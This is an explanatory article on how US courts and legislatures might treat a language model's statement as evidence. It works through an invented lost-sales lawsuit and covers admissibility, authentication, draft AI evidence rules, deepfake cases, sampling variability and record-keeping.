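# When a Language Model's Statement Should Count as Evidence in Courts and Legislatures

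## How evidence rules work and how a language model produces a statement

The law of evidence governs what a judge or jury may consider in deciding the facts of a case. Its rules developed around human witnesses and the documents that people write. Lawyers, expert witnesses and legislators now also cite the output of language models as a reason to believe a claim, much as they would cite a witness. Language models are trained on text and produce an answer one word or part of a word at a time.

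In an invented case, road works close the street outside a shop for several months. The shop sues the construction company, and the owner asks a commercial language model how much the closure cost. The model's answer is that the shop lost about $420,000 in sales and that the model is "80% confident" the loss exceeded $300,000. The shop's lawyer wants the jury to read this answer. Later, a legislator quotes the $420,000 figure in a debate on a fund to compensate businesses near road works. Does the fact that a model produced this figure give the jurors or the legislators any reason to believe it, and if so, how could they find out how strong that reason is?

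### Relevance, admissibility and weight

The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text of the short code that US federal courts have used since 1975. Under Rule 401, which sets a low bar, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome. Judges must exclude irrelevant evidence, but relevant evidence is admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. Rule 403 also allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury "substantially" outweigh its value as proof, a standard that favors admitting evidence.

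Admissibility is whether the jury may consider an item of evidence at all. Weight is how much an admitted item should influence the jurors. The judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight, except in a trial without a jury, where the judge decides both. So allowing the jury to read the model's answer would not establish that the shop lost $420,000, and the construction company could still present evidence that the figure is worthless.

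Judges have sometimes blurred this line. Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, lists conditions that expert testimony must meet before a jury hears it. Furman (2026) recounts in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts treated those conditions as matters of weight and left them to the jury, and that a 2023 amendment made explicit that the judge must decide them. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

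Lawyers call the judge a gatekeeper for this reason. The party offering the evidence, called the proponent, must show that it is admissible, and the opponent tries to keep it out. The judge may consider material that the jury could never see, because the evidence rules do not bind the judge on these preliminary questions, except for the rules on privilege, which protect things like lawyer-client conversations. A judge could therefore read a technical report on the shop's language model before ruling on the printout, even if the report itself were inadmissible.

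### Two standards of proof

How convincing must the proponent be? It depends on the question.

The stricter standard is "more likely than not", also known as a preponderance of the evidence. The judge weighs both sides and finds for the proponent only if the proponent's version is more probable. If both versions are equally probable, the judge excludes the evidence. The Supreme Court adopted this standard for the judge's preliminary findings in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), and Rule 702 now states it expressly.

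The looser standard is "evidence sufficient to support a finding". Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not.

The shop's case shows how the two standards differ. Suppose the owner testifies that the printout shows exactly what appeared on the screen, a former employee testifies that the owner changed the figure before printing, and the judge finds the employee more convincing. The printout can still go to the jury, because the looser standard governs whether a document is genuine, and reasonable jurors might believe the owner. Now suppose an economist relies on the model for her estimate, and the parties dispute whether the model estimates lost sales reliably. The shop offers the developer's brochure, and the construction company offers a test in which the model's estimates were wrong by half. If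 the judge finds the test more convincing, the economist's estimate is excluded, even if a jury might have found the model reliable.

The two standards rest on the view that judges decide some questions better than juries, but not others. In the minutes attached to Furman's report, the committee's reporter explains that judges are no better than juries at determining relevance, but are better placed to decide questions such as whether an expert's testimony is reliable. A draft note to Rule 104, the rule on preliminary questions, adds that the looser standard suits questions that carry little risk of misleading the jury.

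That rule does not currently state the stricter standard, but a proposed amendment would add it. The amendment would also abolish the separate category of "conditional relevance", which covers evidence that is relevant only if some further fact is true. The legal scholar Ronald Allen has argued that all evidence is like this, since some premise always has to connect it to the point in dispute. For example, the model's figure bears on the shop's loss only if the system that produced it drew on information about this shop or shops like it. One committee member objected that she had never seen the existing rule cause trouble in practice, but the committee approved the change without opposition. U.S. Courts is accepting public comments until February 15, 2027.

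### Second-hand statements and untested expertise

Suppose that, instead of a printout, the shop offered a witness who said, "My neighbor told me they lost $420,000." Courts have resisted such evidence for centuries. The drafters of the federal rules explained why in an introductory note, reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). Testimony depends on the speaker's perception, memory and narration. The neighbor may have misread the accounts, misremembered them or put the point badly. Some writers add sincerity, since the neighbor may also be lying, but the drafters thought this was already part of the other three.

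Trials have tools for exposing such faults. The witness takes an oath, testifies in front of the people who will decide, and faces cross-examination. An absent neighbor does none of this. The drafters emphasized cross-examination most, though they called faith in its power to expose errors a "belief, or perhaps hope". They also conceded that plenty of evidence given without these safeguards is better than plenty given with them. They considered letting judges weigh each second-hand statement on its merits, but rejected this because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. They kept the traditional scheme, a general ban with a long list of exceptions.

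An ordinary witness must have personal knowledge of the matter, but an expert need not. An economist may estimate the shop's lost sales without ever having visited it, and may rely on otherwise inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. Because most jurors cannot check the economist's method, Rule 702 requires the party offering the testimony to show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case.

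Three bodies of rules matter for a model's statement:

- **Authentication** requires the proponent to show that an item is what the proponent claims it is, for instance that the printout really is the model's answer and not the owner's own typing. The looser standard applies.
- **Hearsay** rules exclude a person's statement made outside the hearing when a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true, unless an exception applies.
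- **Expert reliability** rules, chiefly Rule 702, require a showing under the stricter standard that the method behind an opinion is sound.

Evidence that passes one test must still pass the others, since a genuine printout can contain a useless estimate. A model's answer fits these rules awkwardly. It resembles an out-of-court statement in form and an expert opinion in content, but no person made it and no lawyer can put the model under oath. Rule 702 is written for witnesses. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output offered without an expert, but it is still a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving closer to shelving the judiciary's AI rules project.

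### Legislatures have no comparable gate

The federal rules of evidence apply to proceedings in the US courts listed in Rule 1101, and the list does not include Congress. Even in those courts, most of the rules do not apply at certain stages, including grand-jury proceedings, bail decisions and sentencing. Members of Congress do not have to collect evidence before they legislate. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), nothing requires them to base a bill on hearing testimony, and a committee must hold a hearing before it acts only in a few situations, such as the annual budget resolution.

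So the legislator who quotes the $420,000 figure doesn't have to meet a burden or persuade a judge, and any restraint can come only from parliamentary practice and from colleagues who ask where the number came from. In court, the figure would help settle what one shop lost. The legislator is instead using it to suggest how road closures affect shops in general, which lawyers call a legislative fact. One shop's loss would be weak support for that even if the figure were correct.

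### How a model arrives at an answer

To apply any of these tests to the printout, a judge needs a rough idea of how the printout came to contain that figure.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word-piece (or token) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numerical settings, so that the token that really did come next becomes a little more probable. After a great many such adjustments, the model can take in almost any text and return sensible probabilities for what follows. The probability of an entire answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each calculated in light of everything before it:

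P(answer | context) = p(w₁ | context) × p(w₂ | context, w₁) × p(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

Truth does not appear in this formula. True sentences are often probable, because much of what people write is accurate and a model must learn a lot about the world to predict it well. But the connection between truth and probability is indirect, and it is weakest for facts that hardly anyone has written about, such as one shop's revenue over a few months.

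In post-training, developers train this text predictor to answer questions. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then people or automated graders score its output, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a question like the shop's usually has no answer key, so a high score may reflect little more than an answer that looks competent.

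The model's input includes more than the question the owner types. The company that runs the service usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the owner may never see. The input also includes earlier messages in the conversation and any files the owner has attached. Many services retrieve documents from the web or a database and insert them into the input, or let the model run calculations in a separate program. Many current models also write out lengthy working before the answer that the owner sees. All of this text affects the probabilities of the tokens that come after it.

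The software then usually draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. In a simplified example with made-up probabilities, the answer so far reads "The closure cost the shop about $" and only four blocks of digits could come next.

| Next digits | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 45% | 62% |
| 380 | 30% | 28% |
| 290 | 15% | 7% |
| 510 | 10% | 3% |

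With the probabilities in the middle column, two runs of the same question would give the same figure only about a third of the time (0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.325). Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the draws are. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, it squares the probabilities before rescaling them, and the chance that two runs agree rises to about 47%. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Even then, a commercial service may give varying answers, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked.

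The printout shows only one of the answers the model could have given. The owner may have asked once, or asked twenty times and kept the answer that suited the lawsuit.

Changes in the input can affect the answer more than chance does. Suppose the shop took in $1.4 million over the same months of the previous year, and the model retrieves a news report that road works cut nearby shops' sales by 30%. Multiplying the two gives a loss of $420,000. If the search had found a report of a 20% drop instead, the result would have been $280,000, below the $300,000 that the model was "80% confident" the loss exceeded. The owner's wording could also change the answer. "How much did the closure cost us?" assumes the closure was to blame, whereas "Why did our sales fall?" allows for other causes, such as a new competitor or a weak local economy. The company behind the service may also replace the model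 with a newer version under the same product name, in which case the construction company's expert would be testing a different system when entering the same question a year later.

A reader of the printout cannot tell from the prose how the model produced its answer. The model might state, just as smoothly, that the closure cost the shop about $420,000 whether the owner attached complete sales ledgers and the model compared them in a spreadsheet program, or the owner attached nothing and the model produced a plausible number for a shop of that kind. An accountant who had never opened the books would probably hesitate, or would at least know that she was guessing, and a good cross-examiner could bring that out. A model's fluency comes from its training on text in general, so it does not show how much information the model had in a particular case.

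The model generates the words "80% confident" in the same way as the rest of the sentence. They may still be informative, but only testing can show whether the model is calibrated, meaning that the claims it makes at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Twenty identical answers to the same question would show that the model is consistent, but all twenty could be wrong if every run relied on the same inaccurate news report.

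### The order of the decisions

A judge considering the shop's printout should first ask what the shop wants to prove with it, and whether the sales ledgers would prove the same thing without the model. If the model's statement is still needed, the shop has to show which model and version produced it, what the input was, and how many attempts the shop made. The judge then has to decide whether the hearsay rule covers the statement, and whether an expert is vouching for it or the shop is offering it without one. To assess reliability, the court needs measurements of the model's error rate and calibration, how consistent its answers are when someone rewords the question, and how easily a questioner can push it toward a preferred answer. If the judge admits the statement, the jury must decide how much weight to give it. The legislator has to weigh the same figure without a judge having dealt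 with any of the earlier questions.

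## Deciding what the statement is offered to prove, and whether the model's word is needed

A party can offer the shop's printout for several reasons, and only some of them require the model to be right. Suppose the construction company accuses the owner of making up the claim in bad faith. The owner could use the printout to show that the $420,000 figure was on the screen before the shop first demanded payment, even if the figure is wrong. But the same page helps prove how much the shop lost only if the figure is accurate.

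If a party asks, a judge who admits evidence for one purpose but not another must tell the jury to use it only for the permitted purpose (Rule 105). Jurors may struggle to follow that instruction when the evidence is a precise dollar figure. The judge can instead exclude the page under Rule 403 if the risk of misuse substantially outweighs the page's value as evidence.

| Use of the model's output | Example | Must the model be right? | Test |
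|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the words were produced | A user's chat log, offered to show what the user was planning | No | Is the log genuine and relevant? |
| Proof that what the words assert is true | The $420,000 figure, offered as the amount of the loss | Yes | Is it genuine, and is the model reliable on such questions? Proposed Rule 707 would govern if no expert testifies |
| Basis for an expert's opinion | An economist builds the figure into her estimate | Yes, as far as her opinion depends on it | Rule 702 |
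| Evidence of how people use words | A judge asks a model whether a street with one open lane is "closed" | Yes, about usage | Are the answers consistent, and do they match real usage? |
| The model's account of itself | The model's answer includes a claim that it read the shop's ledgers | Yes, about its own workings | Do the service's records and tests of the model support the account? |
| A lawyer's argument | A lawyer reads a chatbot's answer aloud to the judge | It is not evidence | Do the law and the evidence already in the case support the argument? |

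### Proof that the words were produced

Chat logs can prove what people did, as in a dispute over canceled federal grants described in the law firm Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). Government staff entered grant descriptions into ChatGPT while choosing which grants to terminate. Their prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. When a plaintiff challenged the terminations, the government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The court rejected that argument and ruled against the government without a trial.

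The ChatGPT logs mattered because they showed how officials had made their choices. An answer that officials acted on would have shown this whether it was right or wrong, so the plaintiff did not need ChatGPT to be right about any grant.

In a criminal case, a prosecutor may offer a suspect's questions to a chatbot about poisons to show what was on the suspect's mind. The accuracy of the chatbot's answers hardly matters for that purpose. The prosecutor still has to show that the suspect typed the questions, and they may be weak proof of intent, since people also ask about poisons out of curiosity or for a novel. The questions are also a person's statements, so the hearsay rules may apply to them even if they do not apply to the chatbot's replies.

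In some lawsuits, the model's output is the alleged wrong. If a chatbot describes a man as a convicted fraudster and he sues for defamation, he offers the answer to prove that the chatbot produced it and uses other evidence to show that it is false. In a product liability suit over dangerous medical advice, the transcript shows what advice the product gave. Because a model's answers vary, the defendant may reasonably ask how many attempts it took to get the one offered in evidence.

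### A lawyer's argument

A lawyer's argument is not evidence, even when the lawyer reads it from a chatbot. Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, addressed this practice in a November 30, 2026, order in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel Corp.*, a workplace disability case. As Wilkins (2026) recounts in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*, the plaintiff's lawyer typed on his phone after each of the judge's questions, then largely read out what appeared. He first said he was writing notes into a system that "pulls up my record for me". When the judge asked, he readily admitted using AI. She told him to argue the case himself, but he carried on.

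Rosenstengel wrote that she saw no sign that the lawyer had considered whether the answers were accurate or helped his client. She did not sanction him, and he told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). But she changed her court's guidelines to bar lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI "when presenting an argument before the Court or during trial" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*). Her order includes a footnote with instructions for "any AI agent reading this order". The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it is unclear whether the footnote will affect any AI program (Reason, 2026, *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"*).

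In the published extracts, the judge objects that the lawyer handed his own job to AI, not that the answers were false. She distinguished this from using AI merely to search the record faster, but her new rule does not, so it appears to forbid even a quick search for a page number during an argument.

The shop's lawyer therefore cannot use the $420,000 figure in a closing speech unless the judge has admitted the printout or other evidence of the figure.

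### Fabricated recordings are a different problem

Much of the debate about AI in court concerns deepfakes, which are realistic but false recordings or images made with AI. Someone who offers a deepfake wants the jury to think that no AI was involved, and the parties disagree about whether the item is genuine. With the shop's printout, both sides may agree that a model wrote every word and disagree only about whether to believe it.

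The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed several recent disputes of this kind at its May meeting. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge compared two video exhibits with a third video of the same supposed witness. In the two exhibits, the speaker talked in a monotone and the mouth movements did not match the words. The judge concluded that both exhibits were deepfakes and dismissed the plaintiffs' case as a sanction. The judge also suspected other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

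Courts disagree about what to do when a party merely suggests that a recording might be fake. In *State v. Amyda*, a woman received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, but the police never found the device that recorded it. The Iowa Supreme Court held that her identification was enough and that general evidence about deepfake technology did not cast doubt on this particular video, as Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. But in February 2026, New York's highest court held by four votes to three in *Matter of M.S.* that a video's accurate depiction of a home did not authenticate it, because people who make fakes often start with real footage. The dissenters feared that anyone could now block a video by calling it a deepfake.

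The committee has drafted a rule for these disputes, Rule 901(c), with two steps:

1. The opponent must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, at least in part. Pointing out that deepfakes exist is not enough.
2. If the opponent does so, the proponent must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

Under the first step, the Iowa video would be admitted, as it was. The second step would change current law, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find the item genuine. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, for example, a federal judge in Virginia accepted a recorded phone call because a witness knew the defendant's voice, although the defendant called the recording a deepfake. Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, objects that a good deepfake can fool people who know the voice.

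The draft is not in force, and the committee has not released it for public comment. Furman explains that the committee wants it ready in case courts need it but has seen few real disputes so far. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had faced a deepfake challenge, and that OpenAI and Meta warn the problem could grow. The low count is some reason to wait, though it can't include deepfakes that nobody noticed.

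Canada is relying on existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes non-binding guidance that warns judges about both fake evidence passed off as real and real evidence dismissed as fake. Judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, and not accept it just because deepfake technology exists.

The draft rule would cover fabricated text as well as video and audio, but it would rarely matter to the shop. If the owner changed the figure in a word processor before printing, the figure was not fabricated with generative AI, so the ordinary authentication rule would apply.

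### Proving the claim without the model

Even when the shop wants the jury to believe the model's answer, nobody needs to settle how reliable the model is if other evidence could prove the same thing.

The easiest case is an answer that cites a document. If the answer cites a clause in the shop's lease, the lawyer should find the lease and offer it as evidence. The rules largely require this, because a party who wants to prove what a document says must ordinarily produce the original or a copy. Looking for the document also exposes citations the model invented, which have turned up in policy reports as well as court filings. For records too bulky to examine in court, Rule 1006 allows a summary or calculation, as long as the other side can inspect the records. A model could help prepare such a summary, and the construction company could check it line by line.

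Anyone can redo a calculation and confirm that 30% of $1.4 million is $420,000. If the model wrote a program to process thousands of receipts, an accountant can read and rerun the program, or add up the receipts another way. These checks test the arithmetic but not the inputs, and 30% may be the wrong percentage for this shop.

Mathematical proof allows the most complete replacement for the model's word. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results under fixed rules. Whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof makes no difference. In 2012 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier and his colleagues completed a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra whose original proof, published in 1963, runs to about 250 pages. A reader can rely on the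 theorem without trusting Gonthier's team, but still has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the theorem.

Few claims in a lawsuit are like this. Many are estimates, such as what a business would have earned if something had not happened. Others are judgments, such as whether two paintings are substantially similar. Jurors can look at both paintings, but no document or calculation settles whether they are similar enough. Still others are syntheses. A model might read forty studies and conclude that road works usually cut nearby sales by a third. A lawyer can check that each study exists and contains the numbers attributed to it, but the conclusion also depends on which studies the model left out and how much weight it gave the rest. Unless someone else repeats that work, the jury can rely only on the model's credibility.

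### Dividing up the $420,000

Most of the facts behind the shop's figure can be checked. City permits and the construction company's logs should show when the street was closed, and the shop's ledgers and tax returns should show what it sold. If those records show sales of $1.05 million during the closure and $1.4 million in the same months of the previous year, they are enough to prove that sales fell by $350,000, without the model's statement.

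The loss caused by the closure is a different quantity:

loss = sales the shop would have made with the street open − $1.05 million

A loss of $420,000 means the shop would have sold $1.47 million with the street open, 5% more than the year before. A loss of more than $300,000 means it would have sold more than $1.35 million, so sales would have grown, held steady or fallen by less than about 3.6%. The only number still in dispute is what the shop would have sold with the street open, and the ledgers can't show it because they record only what happened.

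An economist could estimate the shop's loss from the closure by looking at similar shops on streets that stayed open. If their sales fell by 10% over the same period, perhaps because the local economy was weak, the shop would probably have sold about $1.26 million, and the closure cost it about $210,000. Her estimate also involves judgment, particularly about which shops are similar, but she can explain her choices and the construction company can cross-examine her. The shop could then leave the model out. The rules committee seems to prefer this, since the draft note to proposed Rule 707 states that the rule is not meant to encourage parties to choose AI evidence over live experts.

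If the shop has no such witness, it is asking the jury to accept the model's implied estimate that sales would have grown by 5%. Showing that the model copied the $1.4 million correctly from the ledgers would not help much, because copying a number is far easier than working out what sales would have been if the street had been open.

The "80% confident" part has no substitute. Even if everyone agreed that the loss was $350,000, this would not show that 80% was the right level of confidence, because a model that reported 55% or 99% would also have been right that the loss exceeded $300,000. Only the model's record on many similar questions could show whether its percentages are reliable.

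The legislator has a better alternative to quoting the model than the shop does, because the debate is about road closures in general. Legislative staff could ask the tax authority for the sales of shops near past road works and compare them with those of shops elsewhere. That would take longer, but it would give the legislature evidence about many shops instead of a guess about one.

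## Keeping the record and proving where the statement came from

If the shop wants the jury to accept the model's $420,000, it first has to prove that the model produced that figure. Rule 901(a) applies the looser standard of proof, so the shop needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the page is what the shop claims. The Eighth Circuit federal appeals court has called this a "low bar" that requires only "a rational basis" for the claim, in a passage quoted in an opinion on FindLaw. The owner could meet this standard by testifying, "I typed this question on March 3, and this is the answer that appeared." The jury then makes the final decision on whether the page is genuine, as *What Every Judge and Lawyer Needs to Know About Electronic Evidence* explains.

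### Showing that a system works

Because sometimes no witness can vouch for an item directly, Rule 901(b)(9), printed in the U.S. Code (2011), allows evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". The drafters gave X-rays as a familiar example, according to *Process or System*. No witness has seen the patient's broken rib, so none can testify that the picture resembles it. The picture is useful only if the machine works, so someone has to show that it does.

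Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a party make this showing with a written certificate. A qualified person certifies that an electronic system produces an accurate result, and the party notifies its opponent, according to the rule's text on the Colorado courts' website. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that the certificate comes from an existing procedure for business records. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* lists website contents, data from an app and a security system's entry records as examples of what the rule covers.

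A judge should check whether the certificate describes the language model or the software that stores its conversations. The company behind the service could certify that the software stores every conversation exactly, which would show that the printout is genuine but not that the model estimates lost sales well. An engineer qualified to certify the storage software may know nothing about whether the estimates are reliable.

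### A tracking device and a set of spreadsheets

In 2025, two federal courts considered whether a party had shown enough about the technology behind its evidence, and they reached opposite results.

The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Robert Gafford* (2025) concerned missing mail on a rural route in Missouri. Karen Ressel, who lived on the route, put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope and mailed it to her brother-in-law. Her phone showed it at his home. She then mailed it to herself and tracked it to an address that turned out to be that of Gafford, her mail carrier. Gafford objected that she did not know how the device worked internally. The court held that her test run and her experience using the device to locate her children were enough to show that it was accurate. It upheld his convictions, which also rested on the Ressels' mail that postal agents had found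 in his glove compartment.

*United States v. Gogic* is a drug-trafficking case against Goran Gogic. European police obtained and decrypted messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone network. US prosecutors asked France for the content of accounts they believed were Gogic's, and French officials sent spreadsheets and media files (Expert Witness Profiler, *Legal Expert Was Barred From Testifying About the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The prosecutors offered a certificate that the files came from an "electronic storage medium" holding data collected by European police. They planned no further testimony about that medium and said they had no technical knowledge of the decryption. The defense argued that the police had probably used AI to create the spreadsheets.

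In a passage reproduced by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judge ruled that the certificate "does nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. The spreadsheets were inadmissible without further evidence, such as testimony from someone with personal knowledge. The gap in the record also hurt the defense. The judge allowed its forensic specialist to discuss the spreadsheets' format and metadata, but not how the police had captured or decrypted the messages, or whether they had used AI. Gogic has pleaded not guilty, and his trial had not taken place when the Associated Press (2026) reported on the case in February.

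Ressel had tested her device on a question whose answer she knew, but the prosecutors in *Gogic* had nobody who could explain what happened before the files reached the storage medium. One test of the AirTag was fairly persuasive because a faulty tracker is unlikely to show the right house by luck, but one test of a language model would be much less persuasive. If the owner asked about another shop whose losses were already known and got the right figure, it might have been a good guess or come from the internet.

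Daniel Capra, the rules committee's reporter, thinks Ressel's testimony was enough only because the standard is so low. He sees *Gafford* as a warning of what could happen if AI output doesn't have to meet the stricter requirements of Rule 702.

### Is Rule 901(b)(9) about genuineness or accuracy?

The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the rule's other examples are ways to authenticate a particular item, while this one is a way to evaluate the system that generated it, so he thinks the looser standard should not govern whether a system is valid. Capra agrees that the provision confuses genuineness with reliability, and says the *Gogic* judge arguably did the same. But he understands why the judge did so, because no rule requires all evidence to be reliable, and Rule 702 did not apply because the prosecutors offered no expert. The committee kept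 the provision, partly because repeal might make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines such as electric scales.

Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, argues that Rule 901 requires support only for what the proponent claims the item is. On this view, what needs support depends on how the proponent describes the item. "This is what the model answered" can be true even if the answer is wrong, but "these are Gogic's messages" is false if the decryption software garbled the words or attached them to the wrong account. So the *Gogic* judge had good reason to ask about accuracy, even as a matter of authentication.

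To gauge the effect of repeal, *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 that discuss authentication under the provision. There were only 19. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in just two of them. In ten of the other 17, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate the item.

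Almost all the cases involved phones, computers, GPS or similar electronics rather than scales. Several courts treated accuracy as part of authentication. A court in Mississippi, for example, held that data from a UPS truck was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy.

These numbers suggest that repeal would cause little disruption, although the sample leaves out routine uses that never led to a written opinion. The essay still recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now, because the latest draft of Rule 707 covers only AI and some other computer data might otherwise reach a jury with no check on its accuracy. *Gogic* was the only case in the study that involved even an alleged use of AI, so the study can't show how judges will treat a chatbot's answer.

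The shop could avoid the dispute by claiming only that the page shows what the model answered. Even with a genuine printout, it would still have to show that the estimate is reliable, which it can do only if someone has kept the right records.

### What the record should contain

| Record | Why it matters for the shop's figure |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | An error rate measured on one version may not hold for another |
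| System prompt | The service may have instructed the model always to give a single figure, even when it has little information |
| Full conversation, with attached files | The owner may have written earlier that the loss was "at least $400,000" |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A high temperature makes unusual figures more likely |
| Tools used and documents retrieved | The figure may depend on which news report the search happened to find |
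| Date and time | They help identify the version and the web pages available to it |
| Every other attempt | The printout may be the one favorable answer out of many |

A screenshot of the answer captures almost none of this. The owner can save the conversation and the attached files, but usually has to ask the provider for the system prompt and the sampling settings. A business that reaches the model through its own software can log more of these details automatically, at little cost. Without a log, people have to rely on memory, and the expert in *Matter of Weber* could not recall what he had typed into Microsoft Copilot.

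The owner should also compute a hash of the saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the owner gives the code to the construction company on the day of the conversation, both sides can later check whether the file has changed. The hash cannot show that the file was genuine to begin with. In a Spanish case that also relied on Sky ECC data, the court pointed to the lack of a digital signature or hash value when it acquitted the defendant, according to Computer Weekly.

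### What investigators can recover

If someone ran the model on their own computer, an investigator may be able to recover much of the record. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed and used three popular programs for running models locally (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on clean Windows and Linux systems, then examined the disk and memory. He recovered plain-text prompt histories and detailed logs of which models had run. LM Studio keeps conversation logs in the user's profile, but llama.cpp has no standard location, so an investigator has to find the folder from which the user ran it. Murtuza assumed that the user had not encrypted the disk or shredded files, and he did not study cloud services.

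A local model also helps a court because the user can hand over the model file, and the construction company's expert can question the same model years later. The parties must make sure they have the same file, because people often run compressed copies, which store the model's numerical settings less precisely. A heavily compressed copy may perform worse than the original.

The provider of a commercial chatbot holds the model and much of the record. The provider's logs may show the model version and the exact text sent to the model, but the provider may delete them after a set period or resist disclosing a system prompt it considers a trade secret. Providers also retire models. Even if the transcript survives and the provider keeps a copy of the model, outsiders need the provider's permission to ask the model the same question again or test it on shops whose losses are known.

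A silent update can be worse, because the parties may not realize they have lost anything. If the construction company's expert later repeats the question and gets $280,000, the difference could come from chance, a new version of the model, or a new search result. Without the original version and the retrieved documents, the expert cannot tell which. If the original version has been kept, an expert can run the question many times and see how unusual $420,000 was, though the next run may not give the same answer.

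### Choosing the best of many attempts

Even a perfect record of one conversation can mislead if the jury doesn't know about the others. Suppose the model gives an answer that helps the shop 20% of the time. Each attempt fails to help with probability 0.8, so if the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance of at least one helpful answer is therefore:

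1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The chance is about 67% with five attempts and about 99% with twenty. The owner doesn't need to alter a word and can truthfully testify that the page shows what the model answered.

The owner can also search for a helpful answer by asking several models the same question once each. If three models give a helpful answer 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, asking each once produces at least one helpful answer with probability 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), or about 57%. Rewording the question or leaving out an unhelpful document gives the owner more chances.

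Selecting one answer from several attempts can destroy most of its value as evidence. Suppose the model gives a figure above $300,000 on 60% of attempts for any shop that lost more than that, and on 20% of attempts for any other shop. If the jury starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, a high figure from a single attempt should raise the probability of a large loss to 75%, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Now suppose the owner made ten attempts and showed the jury only a high one. At least one high figure would turn up almost every time if the loss was large and about 89% of the time if it wasn't, so the printout should raise the probability only to about 53%.

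The construction company can do the same thing. In the simplified example of how a model picks its next token, $290,000 had a probability of 15%, so the company would have about an 80% chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts. Each side could then bring a genuine printout from the same model, and the judge would have no reason under Rule 901 to exclude either.

### What a proponent should have to disclose

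A party that offers a model's answer to prove that the answer is true should have to hand over everything in the table and state under oath how many attempts it made, including attempts with other models, accounts and wordings. The rules on authentication don't require this. A party that only wants to prove that the model produced the words, as in the dispute over canceled grants, may need little more than the conversation, the date and the identity of the user.

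If the shop offers one answer as evidence, it should also disclose the other attempts, because the jury can't judge that answer without knowing how many others the shop discarded. The shop might object that its lawyer made some of the attempts while preparing the case, and that the law protects a lawyer's preparation from disclosure. That protection makes sense for attempts the lawyer uses only to think through the case, not for those that produced an answer offered to the jury. The shop can still keep the other attempts private by not offering the printout.

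Some gaps in the record will be nobody's fault, such as when the provider has retired the model. Rewald and Simon, in an article summarized by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, suggest an "explainable-enough" standard, under which parties document their tools so that others can reproduce the work as far as technology allows. A judge could apply that standard to a missing system prompt and consider whether other evidence fills the gap. A party that can't say how many attempts it made deserves less leeway, because it could easily have kept count and nobody else can reconstruct the number with confidence. Deleted chats and second accounts may leave no trace the other side can find.

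The shop and the construction company could avoid most of these problems by agreeing on the version, the wording of the question, the documents and the number of runs before anyone asks the model. They would then give the court every answer, so neither side could pick its favorite and the court would not have to rely on the owner's memory.

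## Whether a model's statement is hearsay

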